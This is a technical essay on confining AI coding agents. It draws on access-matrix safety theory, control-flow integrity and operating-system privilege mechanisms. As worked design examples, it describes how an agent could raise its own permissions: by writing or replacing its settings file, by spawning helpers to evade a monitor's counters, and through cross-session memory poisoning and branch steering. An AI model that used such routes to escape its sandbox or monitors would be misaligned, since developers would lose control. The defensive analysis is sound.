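Suppose the policy lets the coding agent read any file in its workspace and connect to the package server. One of the files contains a password, which the developer did not intend the agent to send to the server. A monitor that compares each call with a fixed list has only one state, so it has to treat the connection the same way whether or not the agent has read the password.

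A monitor with a record of earlier calls can treat the two cases differently. It can also limit how often an action is taken. The agent may have good reason to delete a temporary file, and a monitor with a counter can allow twenty deletions and refuse the next. Basin (2012) points out that such policies, which make access depend on earlier actions, are safety properties. Schneider's theorem therefore does not rule out enforcing them.

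The designer must be able to describe the harmful sequence as calls that the monitor observes, and the monitor must act before the last call takes effect. The monitor's record must also cover every agent whose actions count towards the limit. If an agent starts five helpers and each has its own counter, a limit of twenty deletions becomes a limit of a hundred.

The same thing can happen over time. Chu describes attacks in which a document corrupts an agent's long-term memory in one session and affects its behaviour in an unrelated session weeks later. A monitor that clears its record between sessions would start the second one in the state "no file read". None of the benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that build up across sessions, so there is little evidence of how well any defence works against them. Chu was the only person who classified the papers, so the survey's exact counts are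 uncertain, but the finding that no benchmark covers these attacks probably depends less on one person's judgement.

Keeping a record can also lead the monitor to block harmless actions. The rule "no messages after reading a file" would stop the coding agent from downloading a library once it had opened any source code. A narrower rule that applied only after the agent opened the file with the password would still block many harmless downloads, because the monitor can't detect whether the password has influenced a request. Schneider noted that monitors said to control the flow of information actually enforce a stricter policy. A developer who keeps running into unnecessary refusals will want a way to lift them, so the system acquires relaxing operations.

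### The access-matrix model

A monitor can enforce both a policy and the rules for relaxing it. In one of Schneider's examples, the automaton's state is a grid of subjects, objects and rights. Granting a right is an ordinary step, which the automaton allows only if the grantor has a control right over the object.

A monitor like this can follow its rules perfectly and still let an agent obtain a right that nobody meant it to have, because the rules allow a sequence of changes that leads to that right. A designer who foresees such a sequence can add a rule that forbids its last step. Finding the sequences that nobody has foreseen requires examining every sequence of changes that the rules allow.

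Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, turned this into a mathematical question. They called the state of a system at one moment a configuration and wrote it as (S, O, P), where S is the set of subjects, O is the set of objects, and P is an access matrix like Anderson's. O includes every subject, because subjects can have rights over one another. P[s, o] is the matrix cell for subject s and object o.

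Commands change the configuration. A command has a list of conditions, each of which requires a particular right to be present in a particular cell, and a body that the system carries out if all the conditions hold. The body consists of one or more of six primitive operations:

| Primitive operation | Effect on the matrix |
|---|---|
| enter r into (s, o) | Adds right r to the cell for s and o |
| delete r from (s, o) | Removes right r from that cell |
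| create subject s | Adds an empty row and an empty column |
| create object o | Adds an empty column |
| destroy subject s | Removes a row and a column |
| destroy object o | Removes a column |

The model is deliberately simple. A command's body has no loops or branches, and its condition can't require a right to be absent. Subjects may use the commands in any order.

A command leaks right r if, when it runs, it enters r into a cell that did not contain r immediately before. A starting configuration is unsafe for r if some sequence of commands leads to a configuration in which a command leaks r. If no sequence does, the configuration is safe for r. (This use of "safe" is separate from the term "safety property".)

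A leak in this sense need not be bad, since any useful system lets people share files. Harrison and colleagues therefore advised removing the reliable subjects from the matrix before asking whether a right can leak. In the coding-agent example, the developer can give the agent more rights, so leaving the developer in the matrix would make the answer "unsafe" every time. With the developer removed, the question is what the agent can obtain without the developer's help. This is the appropriate question only if the developer will not be persuaded to grant the right.

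### The coding agent's settings file as a matrix

Suppose the settings file is in the workspace, the agent may write to it, and the settings govern the host (the developer's laptop outside the sandbox). Five rights are enough to describe this. "Own" and "write" have their usual meanings, and "run" is permission to run programs on the host. "Contain" and "govern" record facts about the system that commands need to test. A file or folder needs its own row to hold such a fact, so the model treats it as a subject. Harrison and colleagues used the same method to describe file permissions in Unix.

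| | Workspace | Settings file | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | own | write | |
| Workspace | | contain | |
| Settings file | | | govern |

The matrix leaves out ordinary source files, which govern nothing. When the software on the host reads the settings, it gives the agent whatever access they specify. One command describes this:

```
command APPLY(s, f, h)
  if write in (s, f) and govern in (f, h)
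  then enter run into (s, h)
end
```

With the agent as s, the settings file as f and the host as h, both conditions hold. The command adds "run" to the agent's cell for the host:

| | Workspace | Settings file | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | own | write | run |
| Workspace | | contain | |
| Settings file | | | govern |

The starting configuration is therefore unsafe for "run". No check failed, because the agent had the right to write to the file and APPLY worked according to its rule.

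The obvious repair is to take away the agent's right to write to the settings file, so that APPLY's first condition fails. But the agent still owns the workspace, since it has to be able to add and remove files there. On many systems, the owner of a folder can replace a file in it even without permission to edit that file, and then owns the replacement. If "settings file" means whichever file currently has that name, two more commands describe the situation:

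```
command REPLACE(s, d, f)
  if own in (s, d) and contain in (d, f)
  then enter own into (s, f)
end

command ALLOW_WRITE(s, f)
  if own in (s, f)
  then enter write into (s, f)
end
```

The agent can now restore the missing right in two steps and use it in a third:

| Command | Agent's rights to the settings file | Agent's rights to the host |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | none | none |
| REPLACE | own | none |
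| ALLOW_WRITE | own, write | none |
| APPLY | own, write | run |

Taking away the agent's ownership of the workspace would close this route, but it would also stop the agent from doing its job. A better repair is to move the settings file into a separate folder that only the developer owns:

| | Workspace | Admin folder | Settings file | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | own | | | |
| Admin folder | | | contain | |
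| Settings file | | | | govern |

To see whether this works, one can try each command with every possible choice of subjects and objects:

- APPLY needs a subject with "write" over something that governs the host. Only the settings file governs the host, and no subject has "write" over it.
- REPLACE needs a subject that owns a folder with a "contain" entry. Only the admin folder has one, and with the developer removed from the matrix, no subject owns that folder.
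- ALLOW_WRITE needs a subject that owns something. The agent owns the workspace, so this command can add "write" to the agent's cell for the workspace.

Only ALLOW_WRITE changes anything, and it leads to a single new configuration. In that configuration, running ALLOW_WRITE again has no effect, and the other two commands fail for the same reasons as before. The system therefore has two reachable configurations. Neither contains "run", so the repaired design is safe for that right.

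The repair would fail if the admin folder were inside the workspace. REPLACE could then give the agent ownership of the admin folder, and a second use of REPLACE would give it ownership of the settings file. The settings file has to be outside every folder the agent owns, at any depth.

The proof also covers only the entries the designer thought to include. If programs on the host act on other configuration files in the workspace, each of those files needs a "govern" entry, and with that entry the original leak returns.

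### Why no general procedure exists

This example is easy to check by hand, but Harrison and colleagues proved that no program can do the same check for every matrix and every set of commands. Whether a given configuration of a given system is safe for a given right is undecidable, which means that no procedure can always finish with the correct answer.

Their proof builds a Turing machine out of permissions. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer with a tape divided into cells, a head positioned over one cell, and an internal state. At each step it reads the symbol under the head and, depending on that symbol and its state, writes a new symbol, changes state and moves the head one cell left or right. Turing machines can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. No procedure can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state.

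In the construction, each tape cell becomes a subject. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that this subject has to itself. One subject also has a right to itself that stands for the machine's state, which marks the position of the head. Each subject owns the next one, so that the cells stay in order, and the last has a right called "end". A tape with the symbols W, X, Y and Z, whose head is over the second cell in state q, looks like this:

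| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | W | own | | |
| Cell 2 | | X, q | own | |
| Cell 3 | | | Y | own |
| Cell 4 | | | | Z, end |

Each of the machine's instructions becomes a command. For the instruction "in state q, on symbol X, write Y, change to state p and move left", the command checks that one cell owns the next and that the second cell has the rights q and X. It then deletes q and X, enters Y in their place, and gives p to the cell on the left. An instruction that moves right needs an additional command for the end of the tape, which creates a new subject to serve as the next cell.

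At most one command applies at any moment, so the changes to the permissions match the machine's steps exactly. The right that stands for the final state appears in the matrix if and only if the machine reaches that state. A procedure that could always decide safety could therefore decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no procedure can do.

Harrison and colleagues also showed that not every system can have its own procedure. One Turing machine can simulate all the others, so there is a fixed set of commands for which no procedure handles every starting matrix.

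### What restrictions make possible

Restrictions on the commands can make the question decidable. The 1976 paper has two such results. In 1978, Michael Harrison and Walter Ruzzo studied systems that can add rights, subjects and objects but never remove them. Purdue University's lecture slides, *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, summarise their findings.

| Commands | Is safety decidable? |
|---|---|
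| No restriction | No |
| One primitive operation per command | Yes |
| No creation of subjects or objects | Yes, but PSPACE-complete |
| Additions only, at most two conditions per command | No |
| Additions only, at most one condition per command | Yes |

If each command performs only one primitive operation, the shortest sequence of commands that leads to a leak has a maximum length. In a system without create commands, at most g(|S| + 1)(|O| + 1) + 1 commands need to come before the leak, where g is the number of rights. The repaired example has five rights, four subjects and five objects, so the limit is 151 commands. A program can search for leaks within that limit. Harrison and colleagues noted that, for any fixed set of commands, the search time can be kept polynomial in the size of the matrix.

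If the commands are part of the problem, finding a leak is NP-complete. Anyone can verify a leak by running the commands that cause it, but every known method of finding one may take exponential time. Harrison and colleagues thought that some systems of this kind probably have no short proof of safety. They also considered the restriction to one operation per command unrealistic, since creating a file and making its creator the owner takes two.

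If no new files or agents can be created, the number of possible matrices is finite, and a computer could in principle check them all. The question is then PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the input. All known methods for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. The repaired example has 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable matrices, about 10³⁰, although only two are reachable. Limiting the number of files or agents therefore makes the question decidable, but not necessarily practical to answer.

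The 1978 results show that safety remains undecidable even when rights can never be taken away, as long as commands may have two conditions. Many ordinary rules have two conditions, including APPLY, which tests that the agent can write to a file and that the file governs the host.

### Two corrections and a better definition

In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li (2006) found and corrected two errors in the 1976 paper. Several textbooks had reproduced one of the flawed proofs.

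That proof concerns systems with one operation per command. It assumed that removing a right never helps cause a leak, so an analysis can ignore deletions. Tripunitara and Li gave a counterexample with one subject, which starts with a right to itself, and two commands, which add and remove that right. Until the right is removed, it cannot leak, because the only cell already contains it. Once the subject has lost the right, regaining it counts as a leak under the 1976 definition. A corrected proof shows that the problem is still NP-complete.

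The other error concerned questions about a particular object, such as whether the agent can get "write" over the settings file. Harrison and colleagues had proposed converting these into questions about a right in general. Their method fails if a program destroys the object and creates it again, or if the object does not exist at the start. Tripunitara and Li pointed out that this matters for configuration files, which programs identify by name and often create if they are missing. In the coding-agent example, an analysis that considered only existing files would miss the case where the agent creates the missing settings file itself. Questions about a particular object are also undecidable in general.

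Tripunitara and Li then argued that the definition of a leak was probably not what its authors intended. They preferred to call a system unsafe only if a right can appear in a cell that did not contain it at the start, and remain there after the command finishes. Most later research uses a similar definition, under which the original proof about deletions is correct.

The two definitions treat temporary permissions differently. Suppose a developer approves one command to run outside the sandbox, and the system withdraws the permission as soon as the command ends. If the designer models the approval and withdrawal as a single command in the matrix, the temporary right counts under the 1976 definition but not under the newer one. It counts in the 1976 paper because a program might copy data while it has the right. A designer who prefers the newer definition can still make the right count by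 modelling the approval and withdrawal as two separate matrix commands.

### Take-grant and attenuating schemes

Another way to make safety easier to decide is to fix the rules for passing on rights in advance. Anita Jones, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder did this in the 1970s for a model called take-grant. It represents a system as a graph, with subjects and objects as points and rights as arrows between them. Purdue University's slides give its two main rules:

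- If x has the "take" right over z, and z has some right over y, then x can get that right over y.
- If z has the "grant" right over x, and z has some right over y, then x can get that right over y.

Subjects can also create new subjects and objects without limit, and can give up rights. A program can still decide safety in time proportional to the size of the graph. If everything in the graph is a subject and all the subjects cooperate, x can get a right over y exactly when a chain of "take" and "grant" arrows connects x to a subject that already has the right, so the program only has to look for such a chain.

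The direction of the arrows makes no difference in this case. Suppose a main agent can take rights from a helper, and the helper has no rights over the main agent. The helper can still gain access to a file that the main agent can access. First, the helper creates a new subject over which it has both "take" and "grant". The main agent takes the "grant" right over the new subject from the helper and uses it to give the new subject access to the file. The helper then takes that access from the new subject. This requires the main agent to cooperate, which is hard to rule out if the main agent is a learned component and an attacker can influence the text it reads.

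Take-grant is quick to analyse because its rules are uniform. APPLY has much the same form as the "take" rule, but a rule that needs approval from several administrators does not fit the model. The designers of seL4, a formally verified kernel, nevertheless based a model of its permissions on take-grant.

Ravi Sandhu's schematic protection model, from 1988, gives designers more freedom. Every subject and object has a permanent type, and the rules specify which types can create which. Sandhu showed how to decide safety for acyclic attenuating schemes, where types can't create one another in a circle. A developer might create an agent and an agent might create a helper, but the helper could not create another agent. A subject may create another of its own type only if the new subject gets no rights that its creator lacks.

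These restrictions prevent the unlimited creation that the Turing machine construction uses to add cells. Sandhu showed in 1992 that safety becomes undecidable again if types can create one another in a cycle. Agents that start copies of themselves can satisfy the restrictions, provided that a copy never gets more permissions than its parent had.

### Proving that one design is safe

Assurance about a system whose permissions change may still be possible, even though no procedure can decide safety in general. Harrison and colleagues wrote that their result "should not dampen the spirits of those working on operating systems verification".

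Harrison and colleagues compared the problem with one in the design of programming languages. A grammar is ambiguous if it allows two readings of the same line, and no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous. Language designers can work despite this because they need to know only about their own grammar. They also have a test that recognises a large class of unambiguous grammars, and most programming languages have a grammar that passes it. Harrison and colleagues said they had no equally useful test for permissions, but their theorem does not rule out proving that a particular design is safe. Three months later, two of them co-wrote the report *Proving Protection Systems Safe* (Denning, Denning and colleagues, 1976).

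The coding agent shows how such a proof can work. The repaired design has only two reachable configurations because the agent can't create anything in it, which is unrealistic. A fourth command fixes that:

```
command CREATE(s, f)
  create object f
  enter own into (s, f)
end
```

The agent can now create any number of files, so nobody can list all the reachable configurations. CREATE performs two primitive operations, and APPLY and REPLACE each have two conditions. The system therefore belongs to the class for which Harrison and Ruzzo showed in 1978 that no general procedure exists.

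A short proof is still possible without listing configurations. The designer looks for an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no command can make false. One that works here has four parts: only the settings file has a "govern" entry, only the admin folder has a "contain" entry, no subject has "own" or "write" over either of them, and no subject has "run".

All four parts of the statement are true of the repaired matrix. CREATE gives a subject ownership of a new file, which is neither the settings file nor the admin folder. ALLOW_WRITE adds "write" only where a subject already has "own", so it can't add "write" for either of those two. REPLACE would need a subject that owns the admin folder, and APPLY would need one that can write to the settings file, so neither can run. The statement therefore remains true however many commands the agent uses or files it creates, and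 the agent never gets "run".

The proof applies to the real software only if the list of commands includes every way to change the settings. Schneider raised the same difficulty about listing every way to send a message. When a developer adds a relaxing operation, the proof needs a new check for that operation. Suppose the new operation lets the agent bring an existing folder into its workspace. If the agent can choose the admin folder, the workspace gains a "contain" entry and the invariant no longer holds. REPLACE then gives the agent the admin folder and then the settings file.

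## Memory protection and control-flow integrity: what happened when programs could change their own protections

For decades, ordinary programs have been able to relax the protections on their own memory with a system call, and attackers learned to use it. Since about 2000, designers of operating systems and browsers have tried several ways to restrict the call without breaking the programs that depend on it. An agent that can edit its own settings file poses much the same problem.

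### Writable or executable memory

A running program's memory holds machine code, which the processor executes, and data, such as the text of a web page. Many programs are written in C or C++, which do not check whether incoming data fits the space set aside for it. Data that doesn't fit can overwrite neighbouring memory, including the addresses that determine which code runs next. An attacker who found a missing check could send machine code in place of ordinary data and make the processor run it with all the program's rights.

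Operating systems divide memory into small blocks called pages, each with its own permissions to read, write and execute. Designers responded to these attacks with a rule, abbreviated W^X, that no page may be both writable and executable. Under this rule, the processor won't execute a program's writable data pages, and nothing can write to its executable code pages.

W^X keeps out new code but doesn't prevent misuse of the code already there. Most programs load large libraries, and an attacker can redirect the processor to a library function that can start other programs. *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) showed that attackers didn't need whole functions and could perform any computation by chaining many short sequences of existing instructions, which made the method "every bit as powerful as code injection". The attacker supplies only data, so every page still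 obeys W^X. A later paper, *Return-Oriented Programming*, also covered a second, very different type of processor.

Attackers could also reuse existing code to switch W^X off. On Linux, a process may call mprotect, the system call that changes page permissions, on nearly any part of its own memory. Linux man-pages' *mprotect(2)* notes that this includes making code writable. An attacker who controlled a program's next steps could have it make that call, and injected code would then run as it had before W^X. No check failed, because the process was allowed to make the change and the kernel could not detect that an attacker had chosen it. Microsoft (2017) wrote that most modern browser exploits eventually relied on such calls.

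### Control-flow integrity

*Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005) proposed a way to keep a program on its intended paths even if an attacker controlled all its data. Most jumps in machine code have a fixed destination, which a tool can check once in advance. Others read their destination from memory while the program runs, so an attacker who can change that memory can redirect them.

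The method starts with a graph of every jump the program may make, which the researchers' tool derived from the compiled program. The tool then adds to the program a numeric label at each destination of a computed jump and, before each such jump, a check that the destination has the expected label. If the label is wrong, the program stops.

Abadi and colleagues illustrated this with a function that sorts one list in ascending order and another in descending order. It calls the same sorting routine twice, passing a different comparison function each time.

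| Computed jump | Permitted destinations | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting routine calls a comparison | The start of either comparison function | 17 |
| Comparison function returns | The point in the sorting routine after that call | 23 |
| Sorting routine returns | The point after the first call or after the second | 55 |

In the last row, both return points have the label 55, so the check would wrongly accept a return from the first call to the point after the second. A shadow stack prevents this by keeping a protected record of where each call came from, and Abadi and colleagues built one on top of the basic scheme.

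The checks made a set of processor-heavy benchmark programs take 16% longer to run on average, with slowdowns ranging from zero to 45%. The researchers expected a smaller effect on servers, which spend much of their time waiting for disks and networks. They also examined a number of known attacks by hand and concluded that the method would have stopped all of them except the Nimda worm and a few like it, which made a program misread an input string and start a dangerous program without leaving the control-flow graph.

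The design does fairly well on Anderson's demand for a check small enough to analyse. A short verification step inspects the rewritten program when it loads, so the complicated rewriting tool does not have to be correct. The researchers also proved the design sound for a simplified processor model.

However, the guarantee depends on W^X. If the program can alter its own code, an attacker can remove the checks, and if it can execute data, an attacker can write new code that carries the right label. Abadi and colleagues therefore had to assume that the program makes no system call that undoes either protection. They remarked in a footnote that most software protections need the same assumption, which usually goes unstated because it is hard to satisfy without help from the operating system.

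### Harm along permitted paths

Early practical versions of control-flow integrity used loose graphs, and other researchers soon found ways around them. A precise graph might have solved the problem. *Control-Flow Bending* (Carlini, Barresi and colleagues, 2015) tested this with an idealised graph, which permits a jump only if some harmless run of the program makes it. Nobody knows how to build such a graph in practice, and any stricter one would break the program.

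The researchers assumed an attacker who could write anywhere in the program's data at one moment. In five of six real programs, powerful attacks were still possible. Adding a shadow stack prevented the attacker from running arbitrary code in three of the six. Six programs are a small sample, but the result is hard to blame on a poor implementation because they assumed a perfect one.

The attacks work because data determines which permitted path a program takes. Suppose a program records in memory whether the current user is an administrator. An attacker who changes that record during a request sends the program down the branch meant for administrators, where every jump is in the control-flow graph. An attacker could also change an argument to make a permitted call start a different program, or overwrite the settings that turn on security checks. The check before each jump doesn't record how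 the program got there or examine the data.

Carlini and colleagues also criticised the usual score for these defences, which is the average share of possible jump destinations that a defence removes. In a program with 10 megabytes of code, a defence that scores 99% still leaves about 100,000 destinations, and an attacker needs only a few. The same objection applies to any claim that a policy blocks 99% of an agent's possible commands.

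### Restricting the permission-changing call

Four designs restrict the call itself:

| Design | What becomes fixed | When | What can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPROTECT, from the PaX patches for Linux (2000) | Whether a region of memory is for writing or for executing | When the program creates the region | An administrator can exempt a whole program, and new code can arrive in a file |
| Arbitrary Code Guard, Windows (2017) | Existing code pages, and a ban on new unsigned ones | When the policy takes effect for a process | A separate compiler process can supply code, as can privileged software |
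| mimmutable, OpenBSD 7.3 | A region's place in memory and its permissions | Mostly while the kernel loads the program | Writable data stays writable |
| mseal, Linux 6.10 | A region's place in memory and its permissions | When the program or its loader asks | Some other interfaces can still alter the contents |

The PaX patch considers which states memory can reach, much as Harrison and colleagues did for access matrices. A region may or may not be writable now, executable now, allowed to become writable later, and allowed to become executable later, which gives sixteen combinations. PaX accepts only those in which a region can never have both permissions, either at once or one after the other, so no sequence of calls can make memory that the program has written executable. OpenBSD's default rule, which isopenbsdsecu.re's *Mandatory W^X in userland* dates to May 2016, is weaker in this respect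 because it refuses only pages that are writable and executable at once.

Under PaX, a program can bring in new code only by loading it from a file. An attacker who can create a file on the machine might still be able to do this, and PaX relies on other access controls to prevent it. PaX also makes an exception for some older libraries, whose code the loader has to adjust before use. It grants the loader write access once, then refuses any further request for it.

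Some programs, including Java, rely on the combinations that PaX forbids, so an administrator can switch the restriction off for a particular program. According to Openwall (2011), the virus scanner ClamAV detects when it cannot get executable memory and falls back to a slower method, but other programs may not detect this.

Microsoft's Arbitrary Code Guard places similar limits on the Edge browser processes that handle web pages. The kernel prevents them from making their code pages writable or creating new executable pages. A companion feature allows them to load only libraries with an approved digital signature, which blocks the file-based route that PaX left open.

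Microsoft also had to fix two weaknesses in how the signing policy was applied. The policy covers one process at a time, so an attacker could have started a second process with a weaker policy. Microsoft therefore blocked Edge's page processes from starting other processes. The policy also originally took effect during a process's startup, which meant an unsigned library could load before it was in force. Microsoft changed the policy to take effect when Windows creates the process.

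In 2017, both features were also off if the user had certain incompatible extensions, such as some input tools for typing. Even without those extensions, Arbitrary Code Guard required a compatible graphics driver or a slower way of drawing the page. Mozilla notes that Windows also has a setting that lets individual threads of a process opt out. Developers can use this setting while they move towards full enforcement, but until they remove it, part of the process can still relax its own protection.

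### The just-in-time compiler

Browsers were the hardest programs to accommodate. To run the JavaScript programs in web pages quickly, a browser uses a just-in-time compiler, which translates them into machine code as they run. The compiler has to write code into memory and then execute it, which the restrictions forbid, and a kernel can't easily distinguish the compiler's new code from an attacker's.

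Exempting a browser would leave unprotected one of the programs that most need protection, and running JavaScript without a compiler is slower. Microsoft instead moved the compiler into a separate process with its own sandbox. When a page process needs JavaScript compiled, the compiler process produces the machine code and places it in the page process's memory. The page process can execute the code but never has permission to write to it.

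Threatpost's *Google Project Zero Calls Windows 10 Edge Defense ‘ACG’ Flawed* describes the separate compiler process as Microsoft's way of avoiding a loss of speed. The separation also removes the operation that relaxes memory protection from the process most exposed to hostile web pages. But that process can still request executable memory from the compiler process, so the protection depends on how carefully the compiler process handles requests from a client that an attacker may control. In 2018 Ivan Fratric of Google's Project Zero published a way around Arbitrary Code Guard that arose from this arrangement, as The Register's *Wanna break Microsoft's Edge browser?* (2018) reported. The flaw lay in the boundary between the two processes, and it let an attacker who already controlled a page process run their own code again.

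Microsoft later offered Edge users a mode without the compiler, which allowed stricter protections. PortSwigger's *Latest protections unveiled* quotes the reasons people gave for switching the mode off. Some 42% described problems with WebAssembly, a format for fast programs on web pages that the mode did not yet support, and 29% mentioned websites that did not work properly. Only 15% complained of slow pages. These people had chosen to try the mode, so they may have been more patient than most, but the main drawback seems to have been missing features rather than lost speed. Mozilla's browser, Firefox, would also need a compiler in a separate process before it could use Arbitrary Code Guard, and Mozilla's request to adopt the feature was still open eight years after it was filed.

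### Mappings that nobody can change

OpenBSD and Linux later added system calls that lock part of a program's memory. In a message on LWN, OpenBSD's founder, Theo de Raadt, said he proposed OpenBSD's call, mimmutable, after learning of an attack on another system that had changed the permissions on part of a standard library. Once a program or the kernel marks a region immutable, its permissions can't change, and the program can't remove it or place a new region on top of it.

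The ban on replacement matters as much as the ban on changing permissions. If a program could remove a read-only region and put a writable one at the same address, locking the permissions would achieve little. The coding agent's settings file had the same weakness while it was in the workspace, because the agent could replace the file even if it could not edit it.

OpenBSD's kernel automatically locks most of a program's memory as the program loads. Two special regions have to stay unlocked at that point, according to another message on LWN. For a time, OpenBSD let a program reduce the permissions on a locked region, for example from writable to read-only. Jeff Xu, who developed the Linux version, and de Raadt brought up this rule while discussing that version (2023).

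Xu's *Introduction of mseal* describes a Linux call that seals a memory region's permissions and position, but not its contents. No call removes the seal, which lasts until the process ends or replaces itself with another program. Other Linux interfaces, including some for debugging, can write to read-only memory, and a system that needs to prevent this has to restrict them separately.

Sealing too much memory also causes problems. A program that seals memory it later needs to release can't get the space back. Linux can seal certain regions that the kernel creates in every process, but this breaks several programs that need to move those regions, including gVisor, the kernel that confines agents in some sandboxes. An operator may therefore have to choose between sealing these regions and using gVisor.

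Few programs will call mseal themselves, so its effect depends largely on the standard C library, whose loader prepares most Linux programs to run. *Memory sealing for the GNU C Library* (Corbet, 2024) described a proposal for the loader to seal program code automatically. Whoever starts the program would choose between no sealing, sealing that ignores failures (the proposed default), and sealing that stops the program if it fails. One reader of the article explained that a stricter default would prevent programs from starting in containers that run on an older kernel without mseal or under a filter that blocks it.

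A later version of the proposal, on Linaro's patch site, has developers mark the programs they want sealed, and the loader treats the mark as a hint by default. The release notes for version 2.43 of the GNU C Library list the mseal function but no automatic sealing. In the proposal Corbet described, sealing happens after the loader's final adjustments to memory, which he noted would have been too late to block the backdoor that an attacker planted in the compression library XZ.

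### Tool calls as jumps

An agent's tool calls resemble computed jumps because what the agent has read affects which call comes next, and an attacker would like to choose that call. Researchers have therefore borrowed the term "control-flow integrity" for agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) says that an agent has control-flow integrity if its execution stays within a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. A web page may then influence which planned branch the agent takes, but it can't add a new one.

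Abadi and colleagues could derive their control-flow graph from the compiled program, because the program already contained every jump it was meant to make. The comparison with agents is difficult here because a language model contains no such list and can request any tool at any point. A graph derived from the agent as it stands would have an arrow from every tool to every other tool, so enforcing it would prevent nothing.

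Developers sometimes write a graph themselves, for instance for an agent that handles invoices in a fixed order. *Agentproof* (2026) presents a tool that checks such graphs before the agent runs. It turns a rule, such as "no payment before approval", into an automaton like Schneider's and tests every path through the graph against it. If the graph changes during a run, for example because someone adds another agent, the result may no longer hold, so the tool has to check the new graph. Control-flow integrity also depends on the program being unable to rewrite the code that was checked.

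A model can write the graph if nobody else has. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes ControlValve, a system in which a language model writes the graph and a rule for each arrow before the task starts. Ordinary code checks each action against the graph, and a model then judges whether the action obeys the rule. Rules that are too loose leave a gap for the whole task. The graph is fixed before hostile text can reach it, but the trusted computing base now includes two learned components, the one that writes the graph and rules and the one that judges actions. Other designs that fix the plan in advance face a similar trade-off between a strict plan and a useful agent.

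Even a careful graph would probably be too coarse for the coding agent. No one can list the files the agent will need until it has looked for the bug, and it has to run programs along the way. The graph would therefore need an arrow to the shell, which can do almost anything the sandbox permits. An analyst can inspect the target of a machine-code jump beforehand, but the effect of a shell call depends mostly on the command passed to it.

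That also makes altered data a more serious problem for agents. *SPA* (2026) gives the example of a plan that carries out exactly the steps the user wanted but sends a payment to a bank account chosen by an attacker. For agents that operate a screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes "branch steering", in which an attacker changes what the agent sees so that it takes a harmful branch of its own approved plan. Carlini and colleagues found something similar in ordinary programs. Rules about arguments could help, but *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* points out that they are difficult to write for a mouse click, because its meaning depends on what is under the pointer.

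Even the trusted information used to make the plan may be open to attack. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* treats tool descriptions as trusted, but *SPA* lists them among the things an attacker might control, since a planner reads them when it decides which tools to use. An operator who installs tools from strangers should probably treat the descriptions as untrusted, as *SPA* does.

W^X has no direct counterpart for coding agents either. Memory pages have permissions that the processor can read, but an agent's instructions and data arrive as the same kind of text. If the rule applied to files instead, the agent could never run anything it had written, so it couldn't test its code. Much like a just-in-time compiler, the agent needs an exception. The browser makers' experience suggests putting that exception in a separate, confined process and treating every request to the process as possibly hostile.

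The restrictions on the permission-changing call carry over more easily because they don't require a graph. The software around an agent can read its settings once, at the start of a session, and keep them fixed until the session ends. But a new session reads the settings again, just as a new process starts without the old one's seals. If the agent can write to the settings file in the meantime, it can choose the limits for its next session.

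## Operations that raise permissions: administrator programs, Java, cloud roles and agent settings

The system calls that change memory permissions affect only the program that makes them. Other operations widen what a user or program may do across a whole machine or a company's cloud account. Unix has had such an operation since the early 1970s, and later systems ran into many of the same problems as Unix.

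### Unix: setuid programs and sudo

On Unix, an account called root can do nearly anything, while ordinary accounts can't alter system files. But ordinary users need to alter the file that holds everyone's passwords when they change their own. Dennis Ritchie, one of the creators of Unix, solved this with a mark on a program file called the setuid bit. A program normally runs with the rights of whoever starts it, but one with the setuid bit runs with the rights of the file's owner. If root owns the password program and the bit is set, any user can use the program to alter the password file.

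Anyone who may execute the file can relax the permission limit just by starting the program. The program's own code has to ensure that users change only their own passwords.

The caller also controls the current folder, open files and environment variables that a setuid program inherits. Environment variables are named settings that one program passes to the next, and some of them set where the system looks for libraries or other programs. A setuid program that relied on these could run the caller's code as root. Such a program is a confused deputy, a program that is led to use its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them.

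Designers responded by reducing the caller's influence. The loader now ignores the most dangerous environment variables when it starts a setuid program, and Linux clears the setuid bit if an ordinary user writes to the file. They also reduced the number of programs that need root. Linux divides root's power into about 40 separate privileges. The ping program, which tests network connections, once ran with all of them, later ran with only one, and on many systems now runs with none.

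The setuid program that administrators use most is sudo, which runs a command as root or another user. A policy file, which only root may edit, lists who may run which commands. An entry can grant more than the command it names. The sudo manual warns that a user allowed to run a text editor as root can run anything as root if the editor can start other programs. For editing files, sudo has a separate mode in which the editor runs with the user's own rights on a temporary copy, and sudo then copies the result back.

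Flaws in sudo itself have let users bypass the policy. In 2021 the security firm Qualys disclosed a nearly ten-year-old memory error that let any local user become root, including users with no permissions under the policy. Another flaw, disclosed in 2025, had the same effect because one of sudo's options made it read a system configuration file from a folder that the caller controlled. The developers have since deprecated that option.

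Some newer tools drop features or avoid setuid. OpenBSD's doas does a similar job to sudo with far less code. On Linux, run0 sends a request to a service that already runs as root, which starts the command in a fresh environment, so the command inherits little from the caller. The service must still check whether the request is allowed.

### Windows User Account Control

In the early 2000s most people always used Windows as administrators because much of their software required it, so every program they started had administrator rights. User Account Control, which arrived with Windows Vista, gives an administrator two tokens at login, one with full rights and one with reduced rights. A token is the record that Windows checks when a program requests access. Programs start with the reduced token by default. Any program can request that Windows start another with the full token, and the user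 approves or refuses at a prompt.

Vista showed so many prompts that users complained, and Windows 7 let some of Windows' own programs obtain full rights without a prompt. These programs ran under the same account as everything else the user started, and some took instructions from settings that a program with reduced rights could change. Malicious software could use these Windows programs to get full rights without the user noticing.

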